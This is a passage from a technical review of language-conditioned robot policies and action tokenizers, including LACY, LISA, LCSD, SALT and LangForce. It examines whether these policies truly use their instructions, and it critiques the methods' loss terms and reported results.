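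AuxRN and Aux-Think recover human instructions from demonstrated routes. The follower doesn't choose these routes, so it can't hide a code in them. In AuxRN, information could still pass from the visual memory to the decoder in a form that doesn't affect the action, which is the copying problem described earlier rather than a code in the route.

CCC relies on human-labelled pairs. Alongside the cycles, the follower keeps learning from demonstrated routes and the speaker from human instructions, so both are penalised if "sofa" starts to mean "left". *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on artificial agents that develop their own communication, lists this mixture of supervised and joint training, along with freezing the speaker, among the standard countermeasures against such shifts in meaning. CCC's instructions also seem to have remained readable. When 25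 students chose the most meaningful of three instructions for a route, they picked CCC's 68.6% of the time and those from the speaker of Fried and colleagues 13.2% of the time. But the students only judged the text and didn't try to follow it.

Using human text does not remove the problem entirely. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a speaker helped a listener pick out an image by choosing among human-written captions of it. Every caption was fluent and accurate, but the listener trained with the speaker understood its choices much better than people did, because the two models had learned conventions about which caption to use. A robot and its speaker could likewise exchange normal sentences that mean something more specific to them than to the person giving the instructions.

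### Filtering a robot arm's own data

In manipulation, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LACY*, use a cycle to choose training data instead of sending a reward through it. They fine-tune a single vision-language model for three tasks on a table with several objects:

- The language-to-action task takes an image and an instruction and outputs two points, where to pick an object up and where to put it down.
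- The action-to-language task takes the image and the two points and describes the movement.
- The consistency task takes the image and two descriptions and judges whether they mean the same thing.

The instructions follow templates that describe the destination either as one of nine areas of the table, such as the top left, or relative to a nearby object. Before each task, the model lists the objects in the image and their positions. It learns to do this from 8,000 images and then trains on 1,000 demonstrations of the three tasks.

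A round of self-improvement is another pass through the demonstrations. An instruction might be to put the yellow block in the middle left of the table.

1. The model predicts the two points, describes the resulting movement and compares the description with the instruction. It computes a consistency score from the scores z₁ and z₀ that it gives to the answers "1" and "0", as c = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₀)).
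2. If c is above a threshold, the model already handles this example and moves on. If it placed the block in the centre, its description should say so, and c should be low.
3. For a low-scoring example, the model samples N other actions and writes N descriptions of each.
4. It keeps an action if at least half of its descriptions are consistent with the instruction. The image, the original instruction and the new action become a training example.
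5. Hong and colleagues retrain the base model on the original demonstrations and the new examples together.

No gradient passes from the recovered description to the action, so the follower changes only by training on the actions that pass the filter. The robot doesn't carry out these actions during the round, so the filter checks whether the model can describe an action correctly, not whether the robot can perform it.

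With a separate model for each of the three tasks, the success rate for language-to-action was 78% on 100 new simulated scenes. Training one model on all three tasks raised it to 83%, and self-improvement raised it to 93%, close to the 95% that a model achieved with 4,000 demonstrations. With 100 scenes, the five-point gain from joint training could easily be chance, but the ten-point gain from self-improvement is more convincing. Listing the objects first had an even larger effect, since the joint model's success rate fell from 83% to 52% without it.

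In another experiment, Hong and colleagues started with 100 demonstrations and added 100 generated examples in each of three rounds. The self-improved model was initially worse at producing and describing actions than a model given the same number of real demonstrations instead. It improved with each round and became clearly better at judging consistency.

On a real Franka arm, the joint model picked up and placed the object correctly in 60% of trials, compared with 55% for separate models, and grasped it in 72.5%, compared with 65%. These percentages require at least 40 trials per model, and with exactly 40, the joint model would have completed only two more placements. The comparison tests joint training, not the filtering loop, so it doesn't measure self-improvement.

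The filter gives some protection against private codes, in which the model describes movements in unusual ways, because each description has to match an instruction from the original data. Each round also starts from the base model and includes the original demonstrations, so small changes in meaning are less likely to build up. But the same network predicts the action, describes it and scores the result, so one mistake can affect all three steps. If it mistakes a sponge for the yellow block, it may point to the sponge, describe the movement as picking up the yellow block and score the description as a match for the instruction. More votes don't help if every vote contains the same mistake. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency check isn't trained to catch errors in locating objects, and most failures of the simulation-trained models on real images came from misnaming objects.

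LACY's model must use the instruction to reach 93%, because a table with several objects and many possible destinations doesn't reveal the task. The original demonstrations already create this need for language. The loop adds new actions for the instruction that came with each image, but it never pairs the image with a different task. If each scene in a dataset had only one instruction, the filter would therefore accept the usual action from a policy that ignored the instruction, as the filter for generated navigation instructions does.

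## Discrete skills and action tokens from which the instruction must be recoverable

A robot arm's commands are continuous numbers, so tiny changes in its movements can encode a whole instruction. A codebook, which is a learned, finite set of vectors, removes most of this capacity because the network must replace a continuous representation with one or more of those vectors. A single choice from 20 vectors carries at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

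Some methods put a discrete code between the instruction and the policy to represent a skill, such as closing a drawer. Others use codes for the movements themselves, so that a VLA can predict them the way it predicts words.

### How a codebook works

Vector quantisation replaces an encoder's output with the nearest vector in a codebook. Suppose the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2). The squared distance to the first vector is 0.05 and to the second 1.45, so the rest of the network receives (1, 0).

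A small change in u usually leaves this choice as it was, so the choice itself has no useful gradient. Training gets around this with a straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at e onto u as if the two were the same. Two more terms pull them together. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionCodec*, write them as

L_VQ = ‖sg(u) − e‖² + ‖u − sg(e)‖²

where sg means that training treats the quantity as a constant. The first term moves the code towards the encoder's output. The second, called the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the code. Neither has anything to do with language, and both are zero if the encoder always outputs the same code.

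### A skill code on the path to the action

In *LISA* (2022), Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues divide the robot's controller in two. A skill predictor reads the instruction and the observations so far and picks a code z. The policy then receives z and the recent observations, but never the instruction. It acts on the same code for ten steps before the predictor picks another. The loss is

L = −Σ log π(a | s, z) + λ‖u − sg(e)‖²

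where s stands for the recent observations and λ is 0.25. A moving average updates the codebook.

In a given state, the instruction can affect the action only through the code z, so I(ℓ; a | s) ≤ I(ℓ; z | s). The same inequality holds for a hidden state, but a hidden state may have a thousand dimensions and no obvious replacement value. With the code, an experimenter can change z to another number from 1 to 20 and watch what the robot does.

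In LOReL, a simulated table with a drawer, a tap and two mugs, Garg and colleagues fixed the code at 14 for a whole episode, and the arm closed the drawer from many starting positions. They report a high degree of success but no percentage. They also started the arm in front of an open drawer and varied only the instruction, so the scene can't explain differences in the codes. "Close drawer", "close container" and "push drawer" each produced code 14 in all 20 runs. Code 14 never appeared for eight instructions to open, pull, rotate or move the drawer, or for four others such as "push mug".

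For this one skill, the instruction determines the code and the code determines the behaviour, which is close to what a goal variable requires. The evidence for the other skills is weaker. With camera images as input, LISA closed the drawer in 100% of trials but opened it in only 20% and never turned the tap to the left. Garg and colleagues also tried to combine skills by hand, running code 14 for 20 steps and then code 2 to turn the tap. This worked in one example, but in another the arm closed the drawer and pulled it open again on its way to the tap. They concede that choosing codes by hand works less well than using the trained predictor, because the codes also depend on what has happened so far in the episode.

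The success is partly due to the data. LOReL's recordings come from a robot behaving randomly, and people described them afterwards. Every task uses the same few objects, much as in LIBERO-Goal, so a policy needs some information from the instruction to imitate these recordings well.

### LISA measures mutual information but does not maximise it

LISA has no instruction decoder. Garg and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because the commitment loss already maximises I(z; ℓ) = H(z) − H(z | ℓ). In their account, the loss lowers H(z | ℓ) by making each embedding stick to a single code, while the need to predict actions keeps H(z) high. (The equation as printed has the wrong sign, since lowering that loss would raise H(z | ℓ).)

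The argument doesn't hold for the commitment loss alone. If the encoder maps every instruction to the same code, the loss is zero and so is the mutual information. A similar collapse occurred when Ju and colleagues retrained LISA on LOReL with its official code. The encoder mapped nearly all instructions to two codes, and the success rate was 6.7%, compared with the 66.7% that Garg and colleagues had reported.

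Any pressure on LISA's codes to carry the instruction must therefore come from the imitation loss. In another experiment that supports this, Garg and colleagues grouped the instruction and state embeddings with k-means, a clustering algorithm, and trained a policy on the resulting codes. That policy succeeded in 20.2% of BossLevel missions in BabyAI, compared with 49.1% when the codes were learned together with the policy.

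Garg and colleagues plot mutual information during training, and it rises. But the code in the appendix computes it with gradients switched off, so it doesn't affect the weights. The plotted quantity also differs slightly from I(z; ℓ), because it compares the codes with embeddings that mix the instruction and the state. A predictor that ignored the instruction and chose codes by the scene could still get a high score. The open-drawer test is better evidence, because only the instruction changed.

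### Adding an instruction decoder

Ju and colleagues wanted codes with a more direct link to language. Their method, LCSD, sets out to maximise

F = I(Z; ℓ) + I(z; ℓ | s)

where z is the code at one step and Z is the sequence of codes in an episode. The first term asks for the instruction to be recoverable from the whole sequence. The second asks for the current code to depend on the instruction in the current state. Both matter for an instruction like "open the drawer and pick up the cup", which calls for one skill while the drawer is shut and another once it is open. Written out, the objective is

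F = H(ℓ) − H(ℓ | Z) + H(z | s) − H(z | ℓ, s)

The dataset fixes H(ℓ). A decoder q(ℓ | Z) provides the bound on H(ℓ | Z) described earlier. Its input is the first code from each run of identical codes, with a maximum of two to four codes depending on the benchmark. It predicts the instruction's embedding in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. For the last term, a skill encoder p(z | ℓ, s) picks the code, and the commitment loss keeps the encoder's output near that code. To raise H(z | s), Ju and colleagues reset rarely used codes to recent encoder outputs during the first 200 epochs.

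The encoder picks exactly one code for each combination of instruction and state, so H(z | ℓ, s) is always zero and I(z; ℓ | s) equals H(z | s). This measures how much the code varies between instructions in the same state, and a robot needs that variation to follow instructions. But the resets raise H(z), the variety of codes over the whole dataset. Ju and colleagues treat the two as equal by assuming that codes hardly depend on the state, although they introduced the second term because a code should change once the drawer is open.

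With 20 kitchens and one task in each, an encoder that ignores the instruction could give every kitchen its own code. All 20 codes would be in use, H(z) would be at its maximum of 4.3 bits, and the decoder would recover every instruction. But H(z | s) would be zero, and a new instruction in one of these kitchens would not change the code. LCSD's losses can all be low in this case, so training does little to enforce the second information term in its derivation.

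### What the codes contribute

The most useful comparison is between a policy that acts on codes and the same type of policy given the instruction directly. The BabyAI rows use 10,000 demonstrations. CALVIN is another simulated tabletop benchmark, with a drawer, a sliding door and lights.

| Test | LISA's baseline, direct instruction | LISA | LCSD's baseline, direct instruction | LCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
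| BabyAI GoToSeq | 62.1% | 65.4% | 65.2% | 67.8% |
| BabyAI SynthSeq | 52.1% | 53.3% | 55.1% | 57.6% |
| BabyAI BossLevel | 60.1% | 58.0% | 55.0% | 60.5% |
| LOReL, object positions | 33.3% | 66.7% | 43.0% | 60.2% |
| LOReL, images | 15.0% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 45.5% |
| CALVIN | – | – | 37.5% | 35.6% |

In BabyAI, the differences are mostly within the variation between training runs, though LISA had a clearer advantage on GoToSeq with only 1,000 demonstrations (59.4% against 49.3%). Both methods gain much more on LOReL. Garg and colleagues suggest that the codes help there by separating different ways of doing the same task, which a single policy would blur together when learning from such noisy recordings. If so, part of the benefit comes from handling noisy data rather than from understanding the instruction better.

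LISA's codes also raised success on 15 new LOReL instructions from 13.3% to 20.9%. Most of these instructions combine two tasks, such as "pull the handle and move black mug down". The increase is a factor of about 1.6, though Garg and colleagues call it nearly double.

LCSD's lead over LISA on LOReL depends on the failed retraining. With object positions as input, LISA's own published figure is higher than LCSD's.

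In Ju and colleagues' ablation, presented mainly as curves and maps, mutual information between codes and language rises further with the decoder and the resets than without them, and the codes spread over more of the codebook. These effects are expected from losses designed to produce them. The paper's tables allow a rough check of whether they help the robot. They include results for LISA with resets and for LCSD's skill learning on the same kind of policy, so the main difference should be the instruction decoder. Across all the LOReL wordings, the decoder lowered success from 30.1% to 27.8% with object positions and raised it from 22.0% to 30.2% with images. The resets alone had raised LISA's success from 3.2% to 30.1% with object positions and from 8.3% to 22.0% with images. Keeping the codebook in use therefore seems to matter more than recovering the instruction from it.

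On CALVIN, where each instruction names a single skill, the policy given instructions directly did slightly better than LCSD. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset of 1,216 demonstrations and its varied wording. LCSD was far worse at turning on the light bulb (13% against 63%) and far better at moving the slider to the right (100% against 50%). The success rates are all close to multiples of one eighth, which suggests about eight trials per task, too few to conclude much from any single task.

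Ju and colleagues report no test in which they overwrite a code. Their maps show which words tend to accompany each code, for example code 19 with "turn faucet clockwise". The instruction can therefore be decoded from the code, but this doesn't establish that code 19 makes the arm turn the faucet. LISA, which was never trained to recover its instructions, provides better evidence for a usable goal variable.

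### How a policy can ignore its code

Withholding the instruction from the policy prevents it from bypassing the skill code z by reading the instruction directly, but the policy can still ignore z and act on the scene alone. In the can-and-drawer recordings, a policy π(a | s, z) can do this even if the skill predictor chooses a different code for every instruction.

Even when the opening scene allows several tasks, the policy may stop needing the code partway through an episode, once the arm's position shows which task is under way.

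A policy can appear quite competent even if it ignores its codes. *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Mees, Hermann and Burgard, 2022) presents HULC, a system built for CALVIN that uses a discrete plan instead of a skill code. The plan consists of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values. During training, one network infers the plan from a recorded movement, another predicts it from the goal and the starting state, and a penalty keeps the two plans similar. The policy receives both the plan and the instruction itself.

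With a weight of 0.01 on the penalty, HULC completed an average of 2.64 instructions in a series of five. With a weight of 0.1, the policy learned to ignore the plans, and the average fell to 2.10. It still completed the first instruction in 78.4% of the series, compared with 82.7% at the lower weight. This second policy follows most single instructions, but overwriting its plan should have very little effect because the instruction reaches the action by another path.

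Mees and colleagues also tried an instruction-prediction loss, which trained HULC to predict the instruction's embedding from the recorded video and raised the average from 2.29 to 2.45. A contrastive loss, which trains the model to give matching videos and instructions similar embeddings and mismatched ones different embeddings, raised it to 2.64. The mismatched pairs probably help because the embedding then has to distinguish the right instruction from others, such as the same request with a different colour of block.

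### What recorded movements reveal about verbs

A codebook can also be used at the policy's output. Many VLAs output actions as tokens because their language model was built to predict tokens. An action tokenizer converts a short stretch of movement into a few code numbers and back. Developers usually train the tokenizer first, solely to reproduce the movement accurately, then freeze it and train the VLA to predict its tokens.

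Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, suspected that this discards distinctions that matter for language. A small numerical difference in movement can separate "push" from "slide", while a much larger one may only reflect where the object was. They tested this on 27,271 episodes from BridgeV2 (the BridgeDataV2 recordings mentioned earlier), using the main verb of each instruction, with some verbs merged to leave 17. "Move" and "put" account for 65% of the episodes, so the verb's entropy is only 2.72 bits.

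They trained classifiers to predict the verb from the arm's movement, from the first and last camera images, or from both, and used the loss on held-out episodes to estimate how much information each input gives about the verb.

| Classifier's input | Information about the verb |
|---|---|
| Movement | 1.260 bits |
| First and last images | 1.483 bits |
| Both | 1.542 bits |

The movement therefore adds 0.059 bits of information about the verb to what the images provide, while the images add 0.282 bits to what the movement provides. The 0.059 bits are only about 2% of the verb's entropy, and they are the difference between two estimates that each depend on how well a classifier was trained. "Move" and "put" account for about two thirds of those bits. The people who steered the robot also wrote the instructions, so some of this may reflect individual habits, if people who prefer the word "move"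 also steer a little differently.

The 0.059 bits also differ from the I(ℓ; a | v) that matters for obedience, because the classifier sees the last image, with the cloth already folded or the drawer already shut, and a policy doesn't have that image when it chooses its actions. The movement could reveal considerably more about the instruction when only the opening scene is given, but Li and colleagues don't report that amount.

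They then repeated the test on action tokens from three tokenizers. Bin rounds each number in the arm's command to one of a fixed set of levels. FAST converts the movement to frequencies and merges common combinations into single tokens. A VQ-VAE learns a codebook by reconstructing movements. The verb was harder to predict from all three kinds of token than from the original movement, and prediction generally got worse as compression increased. A classifier's macro-F1 score, an average over verbs that counts rare ones as much as common ones, was 53.0 on the original movement, 43.1 with Bin, and 34.8 with typical settings of the other two.

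The test itself may cause some of this decline. Bin uses 256 levels per number, so it changes the movement very little, yet the score drops by ten points. A classifier has to learn from scratch that level 127 is close to level 128, whereas this is obvious from the original numbers. Bin may therefore preserve most of the verb information but make it harder to use. That could still handicap a VLA, which also has to learn what each token means.

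### Training a tokenizer to preserve the instruction

Li and colleagues' remedy, SALT, adds an instruction-prediction loss to the VQ-VAE tokenizer. The encoder receives eight steps of movement, each with seven numbers. It picks one of 256 codes from each of seven codebooks, and each codebook after the first encodes what the previous ones left over. The sum of the seven chosen vectors, q, represents all eight steps.

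A typical BridgeV2 episode has about 37 steps, or roughly five such stretches. SALT feeds their vectors q₁, …, q_M into a frozen, pretrained language model as if they were word embeddings, along with a short prompt to describe the action. The model must then produce the episode's instruction, with words w₁ to w_n:

L_align = −(1/n) Σ log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}, q₁, …, q_M)

The full loss is L_recon + L_VQ + λL_align, where L_recon measures the error in the reconstructed movement. The gradient passes through the frozen language model and trains the tokenizer's encoder and codebooks. Because the language model doesn't change, it can't adapt to a private code from the tokenizer, but the tokenizer can still learn to produce any inputs that happen to trigger the right words.

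The language model receives no image, so it can't tell from the arm's movement alone whether the robot picked up corn or a carrot. The loss therefore mostly rewards distinctions that show in the movement, such as the verb or the direction. As a result, some codes became very specific. For one code, 98% of occurrences are in "flip" episodes, and for another, 74% are in "turn" episodes. The second code also covers recordings labelled "lever vertical to front", which show the same kind of movement although the label doesn't include the word "turn". The plain tokenizer put the movements from each of these codes into a general-purpose code shared with other verbs.

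To test how the choice of tokenizer affects a policy, Li and colleagues trained miniVLA, a VLA with a half-billion-parameter language model, on BridgeV2 with each tokenizer. They then ran each policy on four SimplerEnv tasks, with 24 trials per task.

| Task | FAST | Plain VQ-VAE | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 54.2% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Carrot on plate | 29.2% | 45.8% | 62.5% |
| Stack blocks | 20.8% | 33.3% | 70.8% |
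| Aubergine in basket | 20.8% | 33.3% | 79.2% |
| Average | 31.2% | 42.7% | 71.9% |

SALT and the plain VQ-VAE share the same architecture, data and policy training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of the added loss well. SALT succeeded in 69 of 96 trials and the plain VQ-VAE in 41 of 96, a 29-point gain that is too large to attribute to chance variation between trials. Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Li and colleagues report no repeated runs. The plain VQ-VAE's score doesn't look suspiciously low, since Dong and colleagues list 49.0% for miniVLA on the same tasks.

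### Why the aligned tokens might help

It is less clear that the verbs are responsible. SALT raised the macro-F1 score for reading the verb from the tokens by only 1.8 points, from 37.3 to 39.1, while the policy's success rate rose by more than two thirds. The score rose more in the policy's own embeddings of the tokens, from 38.3 to 43.7. The four tasks also hardly test verbs, because they all involve picking something up and putting it somewhere else. Li and colleagues say they haven't established that the better-organised codes caused the higher success rate.

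The tokens may simply be easier to predict. For a tokenizer that always gives the same movement the same tokens c, Dong and colleagues' analysis reduces to

H(c | v, ℓ) = H(c) − I(c; v, ℓ)

The left-hand side is the lowest loss a policy can reach when predicting tokens from the image and instruction. It falls if the tokens make fewer distinctions overall, or if their distinctions are easier to predict from the image and instruction. A plain tokenizer uses some of its codes for tremors and other accidental details of a recording, which no policy could predict. A loss that groups movements by instruction encourages the tokenizer to use fewer codes for these details.

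But other losses can do this without using language. Dong and colleagues trained tokenizers to give overlapping stretches of movement similar tokens. After 500 training steps, a small VLA reached 8.2% on LIBERO-Goal with a plain VQ-VAE and 33.4% with a tokenizer whose neighbouring stretches shared 70% of their tokens. Aligning the tokens with instructions also made them more stable, and so did a loss that only compared neighbouring movements. *ActionPiece* (2026) finds, across 55 combinations of tokenizer and benchmark, that success correlates more strongly with how well tokens preserve the similarity between movements (0.68) than with how accurately they reconstruct the movements (0.54).

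Dong and colleagues' attention maps give some evidence that language does more than this. Policies with language-aligned tokens concentrated on the objects in the instruction, while those trained with the language-free loss concentrated on habits of the demonstrations, such as particular grasp points. Attention maps are weak evidence of what determines an action, though. Li and colleagues could have tested whether language does more in SALT by training its tokenizer with shuffled instructions, as Xia and colleagues did with movement descriptions, or with a stability loss that uses no words, but they did neither.

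*X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a contrastive loss to align action tokens with a frozen vision-language model's joint features for the image and instruction. The policy learns to predict these tokens during training, but at run time a separate part of the network outputs continuous movements instead. The policy scored 69.25 on long tasks, against 61.0 with FAST. The two tokenizers differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment. Because the alignment target also includes the image, a token can match it by encoding the scene but not the instruction.

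### Aligned tokens do not require obedience

SALT's tokenizer learns from demonstrated movements and their instructions. It never receives an action that the policy chose, so its loss can't penalise a policy for choosing the wrong task. The policy later learns by ordinary imitation, with tokens as its targets. The information in those tokens divides into two parts:

I(c; v, ℓ) = I(c; v) + I(c; ℓ | v)

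Only the second part requires the instruction. The tokens are a function of the movement, so this part can't exceed I(ℓ; a | v), which is a property of the recordings. In the can-and-drawer data, this part is zero with any tokenizer. SALT might give "put away" its own code there, but the policy could predict that code perfectly from seeing the can. It would output the same code if told to leave the can alone.

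When the recordings contain two tasks in the same scene, aligned tokens could make it easier for the policy to learn to follow instructions. Suppose a cup on the table appears in some episodes with "flip the cup" and in others with "push the cup". If each verb has its own code, the policy only needs to link one word to one token. With a plain tokenizer, both movements might begin with the same general-purpose code and differ only in several later ones, so the policy would have to learn a more complicated rule from the same examples.

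The SimplerEnv results can't show whether this happens. Each of the four tasks has its own objects, and Li and colleagues never gave the robot a different instruction for the same objects. The higher success rate could come entirely from better grasping and placing.

An action token is also a poor candidate for a goal variable, even when it clearly corresponds to a verb. The token is the command for the next eight steps, so overwriting it changes what the arm does during those steps. The policy then observes the scene again and predicts new tokens, with no record that the task has changed. In LISA, by contrast, a skill code is an input to the policy, which can adapt the skill to the drawer's position. Redirecting a policy that uses SALT for a whole task would require changing the part of the network that leads it to choose "flip" tokens over "push" tokens, and SALT's loss does not train that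 part.

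## LangForce: comparing the instruction's likelihood with what the scene alone predicts

Unlike SALT, LangForce is meant to influence which task the policy chooses. Lian and colleagues designed it to reward actions that reveal more about the instruction than the scene does. The objective they derive fits this aim, but the loss they train with appears to do something else.

### What the stated objective would reward

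For a given scene v, the pointwise mutual information between an action a and an instruction ℓ compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

log [ p(a, ℓ | v) / ( p(a | v) p(ℓ | v) ) ]

The numerator equals both π(a | v, ℓ) p(ℓ | v) and p(ℓ | a, v) p(a | v). Inserting each of these in turn gives two expressions for the same quantity:

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

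The left side is how much the instruction raises the probability of the action, and the right side is how much the action raises the probability of the instruction. The average over actions and instructions is I(ℓ; a | v).

In the scene with a bowl, a drawer and a stove, two instructions are equally likely, one to use the drawer and one to use the stove. The robot has to reach for the bowl under both, so reaching for it scores zero. Suppose the policy then moves towards the stove with a probability of 0.8 when told to use the stove and 0.2 when told to use the drawer. Without the instruction, the probability is 0.5, so moving towards the stove when told to use it scores log₂(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits. A policy that ignored the instruction would score zero for every movement.

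The effect on training depends on where the actions come from. If the actions are recorded and training holds p(a | v) fixed, the gradient of the left-hand side is ∇log π(a | v, ℓ), the same as in behaviour cloning, so the objective only gives the imitation loss more weight. If training can change p(a | v), the model can raise the score by getting worse at predicting the recorded actions from the scene alone. If the actions come from the policy itself, the objective would reward any difference in behaviour between instructions, including doing each task when told to do the other.

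If the recordings show only one task per scene, both sides are zero and the objective provides no training signal. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), which builds on the same decomposition, traces the problem to fine-tuning data that demonstrates only a few of the instructions possible in a scene.

### Two orders of the same input

LangForce builds on QwenGR00T, the policy from Lian and colleagues' vision-only experiments. In QwenGR00T, a vision-language model processes the image and the instruction, and an action head turns the model's hidden states into movements. LangForce adds 64 learnable tokens, called action queries, to the vocabulary and passes only their hidden states to the action head.

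The vision-language model works from left to right, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The position of the queries Q therefore determines what information they can hold. LangForce processes every training example in two orders:

- In [v, Q, ℓ], the queries receive only the scene. This branch estimates p(a | v), the prior.
- In [v, ℓ, Q], the queries receive the scene and the instruction. This branch estimates π(a | v, ℓ), and it is the only one the robot uses at run time.

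The action head generates a movement by gradually turning random noise into it. During training, it receives a mixture of noise a₀ and the demonstrated movement a₁, a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁, and predicts the difference a₁ − a₀. The squared error is the action loss, which LangForce computes for both orders. With sg again marking a quantity that training treats as a constant, the full loss is

L = (1 − λ) L_action(v, ℓ) + λ L_action(v) − β [ log p(ℓ | v, Q) − sg(log p(ℓ | v)) ]

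where λ = 0.3, β = 0.1, and Q comes from the order [v, Q, ℓ]. The last term, here called the comparison term, is meant to implement the objective. The parts of the loss train different weights:

| Part of the loss | Weight | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Action loss with the instruction | 0.7 | Vision-language model, queries and action head |
| Action loss from the scene alone | 0.3 | Action head only |
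| Instruction's log-probability after the queries | 0.1 | Vision-language model and queries |
| Instruction's log-probability without the queries | 0.1 | Nothing |

Lian and colleagues detach the queries' hidden states for the scene-only action loss, so its gradient stops at the action head and can't train the vision-language model to use a visual shortcut. They also stop the gradient of the baseline, log p(ℓ | v), because the model could otherwise raise the difference by getting worse at predicting text.

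### The comparison term has no action in it

In the derivation, the first term is p(ℓ | a, v), the probability of the instruction given an action. In the loss, the queries take the place of the action. Lian and colleagues justify this by saying that the queries encode an action predicted from the scene. But queries that come before the instruction are a function of the scene alone. By the data-processing inequality, they add no information about the instruction, so for the true probabilities

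p(ℓ | v, Q) = p(ℓ | v)

and the difference is zero for every example, whether or not the policy obeys. A network's own estimates can still differ, since 64 extra tokens give it more computation before it has to predict the first word. That difference would not be evidence that an action depends on the instruction.

Because the baseline's gradient is stopped, the comparison term's only gradient comes from log p(ℓ | v, Q). This trains the model to predict the instruction from the scene, which could strengthen the visual shortcut. The term doesn't include the queries that the robot acts on, which are computed after the instruction.

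The term doesn't force the scene-only queries to carry any information either, because the model can predict the instruction directly from the image tokens without using the queries.

The paper doesn't discuss this objection, and its conference page has no public reviews or replies. Lian and colleagues' summary there says the method compares what the robot would infer from the image alone with what it should do once it considers the instruction. This description matches the derivation but not the comparison term. They come closest to a reply in an appendix, where they warn that a plain loss on p(ℓ | v) can strengthen the shortcut and argue that their own objective avoids this by tying language to actions. That argument holds for the objective as derived, but the comparison term as implemented has the same kind of gradient as the plain loss.

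Using the queries that come after the instruction would not fix this, because they could copy it. Using the demonstrated action would only train a speaker model. The term would need to use the policy's own actions to match the objective.

### What the released code does

Yu and Ye's *LangForce.py* implements the method for StarVLA, the open-source codebase that Lian and colleagues used, and confirms the token order and the stopped gradient. Another user uploaded the copy discussed here, but its version label, LangForceV5, matches the one in Lian and colleagues' training script. The code places the queries before the instruction in the prior branch and takes the baseline from the instruction tokens in the other branch, where they directly follow the image. The gradient passes only through the prior branch.

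The code also has two features that the paper doesn't describe. One restricts the comparison to the 16 tokens that the baseline finds hardest to predict, which changes nothing for instructions of 16 tokens or fewer. The other is a gate that gives each example a weight

g = 1 / (1 + e^((n − 0.7m) / 0.5))

where n is the baseline's average loss per token on this instruction and m is a running average of n over training. If m is 2 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural), an instruction with a loss of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.88, and one with a loss of 3 gets 0.04. The term therefore acts mainly where the scene already gives the instruction away. That would make sense for a term that discouraged the shortcut. For a term that trains scene-to-instruction prediction, it concentrates the training on the scenes where the shortcut is easiest to learn.

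### An entropy estimate far above the possible maximum

Lian and colleagues offer a separate measurement as evidence that LangForce prevents information collapse. They computed each model's loss when predicting the instruction from the image on 40,000 LIBERO-Goal samples, and used it as a stand-in for H(ℓ | v). The loss was 8.51 nats per token for the baseline, QwenGR00T, and 9.47 for LangForce. They interpret the higher loss as a sign that LangForce preserves a healthy uncertainty about the task, while the baseline is overconfident.

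LIBERO-Goal has only ten instructions, so H(ℓ | v) is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats for a whole instruction. If an instruction has eight tokens, the reported losses add up to about 68 and 76 nats. A model that gave the ten sentences equal probability would have a loss of 2.30 nats in total, or 0.29 per token. The bound from Barber and Agakov implies that a predictor's loss is the entropy plus a penalty for predicting badly, and nearly all of the loss here is the penalty. The higher value for LangForce means that its text predictions fit these sentences worse, not that it is more uncertain about which of the ten tasks to do.

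Lian and colleagues suggest that the loss comes mostly from the nouns, because the sentences share a repetitive structure. That explanation doesn't fit the numbers either. If the model predicted half the tokens in an instruction with almost no loss, the other half would have to average about 19 nats each to bring the overall average to 9.47. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 152,000 tokens would give a loss of only 11.9 nats per token.

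The measurement also poses a problem for the analysis of the comparison term. If the term trains the model to predict instructions from scenes, LangForce should predict them better than the baseline, but it predicted them worse. One possible explanation is that the measurement placed the queries differently from training, which puts them between the image and the instruction. The paper doesn't say where the measurement put them. Another is that the comparison term had almost no effect because of the gate. If the published runs used the default settings in the code, the gate would give a typical example a weight of about 0.003 at the average loss of 9.47.

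The models' answers to ordinary questions support the same conclusion. After robot training, QwenGR00T produces gibberish even for text-only prompts. A version trained with a plain scene-to-instruction loss remains fluent but answers open-ended questions with robot commands, such as one about moving broccoli next to a blue brush. LangForce gives normal answers, though not always correct ones. It would probably produce similar commands if its comparison term had trained scene-to-instruction prediction as strongly as the plain loss did. However, the paper shows only a few selected examples and doesn't give the weight of the plain loss.

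### What the ablations isolate

The main ablations use the four WidowX tasks in SimplerEnv. Lian and colleagues trained on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal and ran 480 trials per task.

| Variant | Queries | Scene-only action loss | Instruction term | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenGR00T baseline | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Plain scene-to-instruction loss | – | – | Plain | 56.9% |
| Queries alone | Yes | – | – | 57.5% |
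| Two branches, β = 0 | Yes | Yes | – | 61.3% |
| Comparison term, λ = 0 | Yes | – | Comparison | 63.3% |
| Full LangForce | Yes | Yes | Comparison | 66.5% |

The last four rows cover every combination of the comparison term and the scene-only action loss. Adding the comparison term raises success by 5.8 points without the scene-only action loss and by 5.2 points with it. Adding the scene-only action loss raises success by 3.8 points without the comparison term and by 3.2 points with it. Because each component gives a similar gain in both cases, the gains are less likely to be accidents of one training run.

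The scene-only action loss trains only the action head, so its gain can't come from the vision-language model understanding instructions better. Lian and colleagues suggest that this branch absorbs the biases in the data so the other branch can focus on language. But both branches share one action head, and the method never subtracts the scene-only prediction from the policy's output. It seems more likely that the action head benefits from learning the movements under more varied inputs.

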